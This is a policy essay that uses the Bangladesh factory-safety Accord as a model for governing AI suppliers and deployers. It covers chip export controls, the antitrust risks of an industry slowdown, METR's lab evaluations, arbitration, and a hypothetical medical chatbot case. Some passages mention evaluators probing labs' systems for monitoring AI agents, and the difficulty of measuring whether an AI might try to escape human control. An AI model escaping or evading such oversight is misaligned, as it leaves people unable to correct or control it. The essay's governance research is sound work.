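Microsoft is the clearest case of a supplier enforcing its terms against a powerful deployer abroad. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's action did not stop the surveillance.

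In all these cases the company decided whether to act. No outsider could have made Microsoft enforce its terms. A binding agreement would differ mainly in giving someone the right to compel enforcement.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks must verify who their clients are, and several researchers want cloud companies to do the same. Their proposals build on work by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who argued that the US government should require such checks for advanced AI development. In the process described by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the provider verifies the customer's identity, who ultimately owns and runs it, and what it plans to do with the computing. The provider then counts the customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and raises a warning as the total approaches a regulatory threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*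 (2025) would make the checks compulsory, have regulators inspect the records, and require providers to refuse unverified customers above the threshold.

These checks suit the training of large models, which takes enormous amounts of computing. The clinic's chatbot would use far too little to come near the threshold. To catch it, the provider would have to look at what the chatbot tells patients, and *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training does. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. It finds it more promising to watch for unusual patterns of computing in dangerous tasks that need a lot of it, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

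A customer refused by one supplier can also split its work between several providers or countries. *Beyond Training* cites a researcher named Alexander, who argues that efficient open-weight models have made control through computing partly obsolete because deployment no longer depends on a few cloud companies. The paper itself concludes, more mildly, that control through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient.

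### Chip controls and Megaspeed

Chips are the hardest part of the supply chain to replace, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since October 2022. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how a buyer can get round a supplier's refusal. According to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), the Commerce Department barred chip sales in autumn 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Companies shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean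 on paper.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Such a transfer would resemble a shipowner's change of flag.

In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not answer for whom his customers sold to. Walmart gave much the same explanation after Rana Plaza. McGuire concludes that governments take a risk when they leave export controls to private companies. An agreement would have to cover resellers as well as makers.

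The US government tightened the rules in November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres must now investigate who ultimately owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far more than a hospital chatbot would need. The rule is about national security, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, whatever their effect on people.

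### Certifying whole countries

Some researchers favor pressuring governments instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators apply agreed minimum standards to the most capable models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

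Many international agreements fail because each member waits for another to punish the offender. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so that a government that stopped enforcing them could lose its own certificate. Members would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans. Poorer countries could have the organisation monitor companies for them, which would help governments that have AI laws but lack the staff to apply them.

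The import ban has the same weakness as the diamond scheme. A customs officer can't tell from a shipment of medicines or shirts whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The certifiers would also have to compare very different laws. The study of twenty middle powers found that almost all address the same four functions of AI governance, but their rules differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold.

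A related American plan, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, has already failed. It would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and controlled the export of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. The United States therefore still puts some pressure on whole countries, though it acts alone.

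### Contracts among developers

The published proposals for contracts among AI companies concern pauses in development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and the other developers pause work on similar models once notified. They resume only after an investigation and once the model meets a safety threshold.

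Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, or be required to pause by law. The contract between developers is the closest to the Accord, but its only parties are competitors, with no equivalent of the unions, which had their own reasons to bring a case.

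Interest in jointly slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

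### Competition law

Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They argue that a joint slowdown gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they say an agreement to do it together violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

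The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said two days later that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk and Altman's as proof of intent. The Accord's brands benefited from signing in public, but AI companies that did the same would be giving plaintiffs evidence against them.

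American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without hearing any justification, and weigh the benefits and harms of the rest under the "rule of reason". Felstead thinks a contract to pause risks automatic condemnation as a restriction on output. Arguing that the contract protects the public may not help. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites a case in which engineers defended limits on price competition as necessary for safety, and the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the antitrust laws.

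An Accord for AI would add a joint refusal to supply particular deployers. The closest precedent is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), in which dress manufacturers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They sent inspectors to the shops and set up tribunals to hear disputes. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal, and held that it would have been illegal even if the copying had been unlawful. In 1985 the Court limited automatic condemnation of joint refusals mainly to groups with market power or control over something that others need in order to compete. A group of AI suppliers without market power would therefore be less likely to face automatic condemnation, but it would also have little leverage over deployers. The Accord's brands jointly refused to buy from more than 200 factories, but the supplier known to have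 challenged the refusal, Smart Jeans, did so in Dhaka under Bangladeshi law.

Companies that pause because a law requires it do not break antitrust law. Felstead also thinks it is arguable that the rule of reason would apply if each developer contracts separately with an independent auditor that applies objective tests. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, the ban on cartels does not cover agreements whose sole aim is to ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding treaty. No AI treaty yet contains requirements that precise.

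American officials could also review a draft agreement in advance and say whether they would challenge it. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most respondents opposed a special exemption for AI safety but welcomed this kind of guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Trump administration seems to share that suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Calling the request "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors.

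### Whose rules

A government in Dhaka or Nairobi could reasonably object that companies in California would be deciding which AI services its citizens may use. Bangladesh's factory owners resented the Accord for similar reasons. The American chip rule strengthens this objection. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports. An Indonesian company building a data centre in Indonesia therefore needs the American government's permission for the chips, while an American competitor building there does not.

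Trager and colleagues accept that many countries now have no meaningful say in AI governance. They want states without leading AI companies to sit on the certifying organisation's board, along with technical experts and civil society groups. The Accord, too, was more legitimate because Bangladeshi unions signed it from the start. Sharing control has a drawback, though, as the unions found once factory owners sat on the RMG Sustainability Council's board.

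Suppliers could avoid much of the objection to enforcing terms abroad by enforcing the host country's own rules. Bangladesh's draft AI policy bans social scoring, for example, and signatories could promise Bangladeshi regulators or campaign groups not to supply systems for it there. The companies would then be using their leverage to enforce a rule that the country had chosen but could not yet apply. This would not work where the government itself deploys the system, or where the country has no rule against the danger.

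A supplier that faced claims over its customers in a poor country might also stop serving that country, as electronics companies stopped buying Congolese tin. Clinics that had followed the rules would then lose their models along with those that had not. To prevent that, suppliers would have to promise in the agreement to keep serving deployers that comply. The Accord brands made a similar promise to maintain orders for two years, but the suppliers' promise would have to last longer.

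## Who would inspect AI systems and who could bring a claim

Suppliers that promise to keep serving compliant deployers need a way to tell which deployers comply. Someone outside the companies must also be able to bring a claim when a supplier ignores a bad result. Under the Accord, engineers inspected the factories and unions could bring claims. AI already has skilled evaluators, but the companies set the terms of their work, and no group fits the unions' role well.

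### Inspecting something that changes

Factory buildings change, but usually more slowly than AI systems. Rana Plaza gained illegal floors, and workers died at the factory in Karachi within weeks of its certification. Still, the columns an engineer measures in March are usually there in June, and engineers broadly agree on what makes a stairwell safe. A developer can replace the model behind a medical chatbot overnight. The deployer can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, connect it to a pharmacy or start marketing it to parents of sick babies, and any of these changes may alter the risk.

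Software is easier to inspect in one way, because an evaluator can send test questions from another country and repeat them on every new version. But detecting rare dangerous answers takes many test conversations. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a share r of conversations, the chance that n test conversations turn up none is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% sure that r is below one in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. Grading them would take a doctor 250 hours at five minutes each, and strictly the count starts again after an update. A chatbot that passed could still give almost 100 dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations.

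A chatbot's good test score may not carry over to patients. In 2025 Bean and colleagues at Oxford reported a randomised study in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and some with whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the people without them. The models dated from 2024, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap. Still, the study shows why an inspector has to test a chatbot with the kind of people who use it. Someone also has to check at the clinic that a doctor reads the chatbot's answers.

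The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial answer to the problem of updates. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Changes within an approved plan need no new application. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a new inspection only for changes outside the plan.

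### What evaluators get to see

METR, an American non-profit, does much of the independent testing of the most capable AI models. According to METR, in 2026 its staff tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. They also spent three weeks at a time probing the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents.

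METR's access and freedom to publish vary between jobs. The table compares the terms described in three of its publications: *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*; *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026); and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Work | What METR saw | What the company could do |
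|---|---|---|
| Risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Withdraw silently before approving disclosures, or redact its own information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
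| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had |

In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get "employee-like access". It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. That removes the worst flaw of the factory audits, which the owner or the brand paid for.

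METR still needs the companies to give it access. Its staff admit that wanting to keep good relations with them influenced the early 2026 report. They set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for publishing these limits. But a developer that turns METR away risks only bad publicity, whereas a Bangladeshi factory owner who refused to admit the Accord's engineers risked losing every customer that had signed it.

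Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

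The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company has until 31 January to write its own minimum internal standards for its safety controls, so the auditors could start a month before the standards they are checking exist.

### Standards to inspect against

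In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit the most serious risks. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outside investigators should for now act more like scientists, producing and publishing evidence so that shared standards can follow.

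Existing AI standards mostly concern procedures. Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, if an auditor they choose and pay finds that they have a working system for managing AI risks. The certificate does not show that a particular model is safe, just as the SA8000 certificate did not show that the exits in Karachi were open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

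Europe has gone further. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree to let independent outsiders test their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint experts to examine it. But Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and the Commission cited the delay as a reason to postpone the duties for those systems.

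Cotra's objection applies less to ordinary deployment. Doctors can agree that a chatbot should send a patient with crushing chest pain to hospital. HealthBench, a public test OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors who have practised in 60 countries. An inspectorate would not want to rely on a test that a developer built and that other developers can train for, but it could use HealthBench as a starting point. An AI agreement would be more workable if it began with medical advice or hiring, where professional standards exist, and addressed loss of control later.

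### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's November assessment is the most detailed outside inspection of an AI company so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. According to METR's own description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they saw figures on the computing used for training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

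Readers cannot check much of this. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out.

Inside access still affected what the public learned. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the report would have had trouble making that case.

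Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because faster progress across the industry is part of the danger METR was assessing. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

One way round this would be to show the evidence to a public body in private. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, conceding that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calling the decision a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026). Commons committees can take evidence in confidence,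 so the refusal suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to rely on that protection.

The Accord's rules made a factory's dangers public but kept its buyers secret, and the owner had no right to delete anything. With METR's assessment, by contrast, the public knows the company's name but not most of the evidence.

Many findings about deployed AI, though, could be published without revealing trade secrets, just as a report of a missing fire door can. For example, reporting that a chatbot told 12 of 3,000 test patients with signs of a heart attack to rest at home would not help a rival train a better model. An agreement could therefore require inspection reports on deployed products to be published in full, except for training methods and findings that would help someone do harm.

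The agreement should also have someone other than the company do the redacting. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017), the tribunal in the Accord arbitrations did something similar. After consulting both sides, it issued a protocol for publishing its decisions and some other documents once they had been redacted. An AI inspectorate could assign redaction to a neutral reviewer who sees everything and records why each passage was removed.

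### Who would complain

The unions that signed the Accord had members inside the factories. Those members could see whether an exit was locked, could die in a fire if it was, and belonged to a union that could bring a case. In AI, the people who can see a fault, the people it could harm and the organisations that can bring a case are different groups.

UNI Global Union, which signed the Accord and brought both arbitrations, has spent several years organising the people who review harmful posts and prepare data for AI. Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023) describes how more than 150 moderators for TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT resolved to form Africa's first content moderators' union. In April 2025, workers from nine countries launched a global alliance of moderators' unions in Nairobi, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch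 first-ever global alliance* (2025). Dachwitz's *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (2026) reports on a new network, Data Workers United, which aims to connect data workers across countries and support them in labour disputes.

The alliance has written eight protocols on moderators' working conditions, including limits on exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, round-the-clock counselling and the right to join a union. In a survey of 206 moderators reported in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 81% said their employer should do more for their mental health. The contractor Telus said it already met the demands, and Meta said it ran audits to check that contractors provided on-site support, according to Interaksyon's *Content moderators for Big Tech unite to tackle mental trauma*. Clothing brands also pointed to their audits before Rana Plaza. No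 company appears to have signed the protocols as a contract that the unions could enforce through arbitration.

An agreement covering content moderators would resemble the Accord more closely than anything else in AI, with a famous buyer, a supplier, workers at risk and a union that represents them. It would not help a patient misled by a chatbot, because moderators' unions don't represent patients. Unions of nurses and care workers are better placed to help, since their members can see how a hospital uses an AI system. But the riskiest chatbots are those used without a nurse or doctor, where no worker is present to report a problem.

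Consumer and patient groups do represent the people at risk. In the EU, approved groups can sue on consumers' behalf, including over breaches of the AI Act. That right protects consumers in Europe, so a group in Paris could not use it for patients in Dhaka. Patient groups also lack the kind of information that unions got from their members at work. A patient who gets bad advice at home may never find out that it was bad, let alone which company's model produced it. Many groups have little money, and some take funding from the industries they would have to challenge.

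Insurers have money, expert staff and records of past claims, but no reason to pursue a remedy for anyone else. An insurer that finds a chatbot dangerous can raise the premium or exclude AI from the policy, but the chatbot may stay on sale. Insurers also have no influence over a deployer that carries no insurance.

Regulators can demand records and punish lies, which no private group can do. But a regulator's powers usually apply only within its own country, and the countries that most need help have no specialist AI regulator. Governments may also be reluctant to argue as one party among several before a private tribunal. A public body might fit better as neutral chair, the role the International Labour Organization held in the Accord. The World Health Organization has published guidance on AI in health and would be a natural candidate to chair a medical agreement, though it has no experience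 of resolving disputes between companies and patients.

The best claimant would probably be a local patients' group acting with an international consumer federation. The local group would hear the complaints, and the federation could pay lawyers and would still exist five years later. Because neither group would have members inside the workplace, the agreement would have to open a complaints line to patients and staff and give both groups the inspectors' full reports.

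### An arbitration clause that works across borders

The Accord's arbitration clause shows what to avoid. On the day the Accord was signed, the arbitration scholar Alford (2013) pointed out in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* that it named no seat, no governing law and no proper set of arbitration rules. The courts of the seat supervise the arbitration, and Alford warned that without one it was not obvious which court could order a reluctant brand to take part. He expected the parties to "muddle through", and they did, but only because both brands eventually agreed on The Hague as the seat.

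Arbitration requires consent. Developers and cloud companies would consent by signing the agreement, and could pass some duties on to deployers through their terms of service. A patient has signed nothing with the developer, but the developer can make an open offer to arbitrate with anyone injured by its customers' products, and the patient accepts by filing a claim. Governments have made similar offers to foreign investors in thousands of treaties. The offer should leave patients free to go to court instead. American companies often require customers to arbitrate individually, which shields the companies from group lawsuits, and an AI agreement should not extend that practice.

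The dispute clause also has to be broad enough to cover injuries to third parties. The Accord's clause covered disputes "arising under" the agreement, which Alford read as including breach of contract but not such injuries.

A company that loses an arbitration can resist enforcement under the New York Convention by showing, for example, that it never validly agreed to arbitrate, that it had no fair chance to present its case, or that the award decides matters outside the clause. A court can also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy. American courts read this exception narrowly. In 1974 a federal appeals court enforced an award against Parsons & Whittemore, an American company that had abandoned a project in Egypt around the 1967 war. The company argued that American foreign policy had required it to leave, but the court held that the exception covered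 only violations of "the forum state's most basic notions of morality and justice".

Competition law is a greater threat to an AI agreement. The European Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999) that the EU's ban on cartels counts as public policy when a court reviews an arbitration award. The US Supreme Court said in *Mitsubishi v Soler* (1985) that American courts could check at the enforcement stage whether arbitrators had dealt with antitrust claims. A developer that lost an arbitration could therefore argue that the award enforces an illegal joint refusal to supply. Separate contracts between each supplier and a neutral body would weaken that defence too.

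The United States also applies the Convention only to disputes that its law considers commercial, and a developer might argue that a safety promise to a patients' group is not commercial. Parties who choose the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration agree that their dispute is commercial for the Convention's purposes, though a court could still disagree. A team led by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, published the Hague Rules in December 2019, adapting the United Nations rules that the Accord cases used.

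The Hague Rules differ from ordinary arbitration rules in other useful ways. Hearings and key documents are public by default, except where confidential information or people's safety needs protection. Arbitrators can order a company to act as well as pay, and must satisfy themselves that the award is compatible with human rights. Parties can agree to change these terms, so an AI agreement would have to forbid that. The rules also cannot force anyone to arbitrate without their consent. No arbitration under them appears to be public knowledge so far, so it is unclear how well they work.

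The cost of bringing claims could make the system unworkable. Even with free lawyers, the Accord's unions had to pay towards the tribunal, and a claim about a chatbot would also require paying doctors and software experts. The signatories could pay into a legal fund for claimants, as the Accord's brands paid for engineers. The contract would have to fix the amount so that companies could not cut it after losing a case.

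### One dispute, from complaint to remedy

In a hypothetical case, a French company builds a medical chatbot on a model it rents from a California developer. French officials refuse to let the chatbot advise patients without a doctor, so the company sells it in Bangladesh. The developer has signed an agreement with a Bangladeshi patients' group and an international consumer federation. It has promised not to supply a medical product that the customer's home regulator has refused, unless the regulator in the country of sale approved the product knowing of the refusal.

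A man in Dhaka asks the chatbot about chest pain. It tells him he has indigestion, and he dies of a heart attack. His family complains to the patients' group, which has to find out whose model the chatbot uses. The Accord's brands had to list their factories with its staff, but no developer has ever had to list its customers' products with an outside body that includes patients' representatives. **This step has no precedent.**

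The inspectors ask the French company for the man's conversation with the chatbot and the version he used. Evaluators have seen a developer's internal data, but only with the developer's cooperation. **No private inspectorate has had a contractual right to a foreign deployer's old versions and patient records.** The company would have to keep both, and the family would have to consent to the use of the man's records.

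The inspectors do not need to prove that the chatbot caused the death. They need only show that the French refusal stands and that no Bangladeshi regulator has approved the product. They give the company 30 days to put doctors in charge of the answers or withdraw, much as the Accord's staff gave notice to factories. The company does nothing. The developer, which would lose a paying customer, keeps supplying it. Developers have cut off customers before on their own initiative, but **no outsider has had a contractual right to make one do so.**

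The patients' group then complains to the agreement's committee, which splits evenly, with companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. The Accord tribunal held in 2017 that a tie does not block arbitration, and the new contract would say so. The group and the federation file their claim in The Hague. Unions have brought such a case against a brand, but no patients' group has brought one against an AI developer. The first Accord case took two years, so the group would immediately ask the tribunal to suspend supply to the chatbot until the case is decided. The Accord's unions are not known to have sought such an order.

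The developer argues that it told its customer to comply and can do no more. The Accord left that defence open, because "require" was ambiguous and both cases settled. Here the contract makes the developer's failure to stop supplying within 30 days a breach in itself. **No tribunal has ever ruled on a term like that.**

Its better argument is that Bangladesh has fewer than one doctor for every 1,000 people, and that many patients would get no advice at all without the chatbot. A French refusal made with French patients in mind may be wrong for Bangladesh. The contract leaves the decision to Bangladesh's regulator, but if the regulator cannot assess chatbots, a useful product could stay off the market by default. A panel of Bangladeshi doctors with the power to grant temporary approval would reduce this risk.

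Suppose the group wins, and the tribunal orders the developer to stop supplying the chatbot until doctors review its answers and to pay for tracing other patients who received dangerous advice. The $2 million that one brand paid for factory repairs is a distant precedent for the order to pay. There is no precedent for the order to stop supply, or for compensating the man's family. The family could claim only if the developer had made an open offer to injured patients. Otherwise they would have to sue the French company in court, and could meet the obstacles that stopped the Rana Plaza families in Canada.

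If the developer ignores the award, the group asks a federal court in California to enforce it. The developer argues that the agreement is an illegal boycott. American courts have long applied the Convention, but no court appears to have enforced an award under a supply-chain agreement of this kind. The French company never signed the agreement, so the award would not bind it. It could move the chatbot to an open-weight model, and then only the authorities in France or Bangladesh could stop it.
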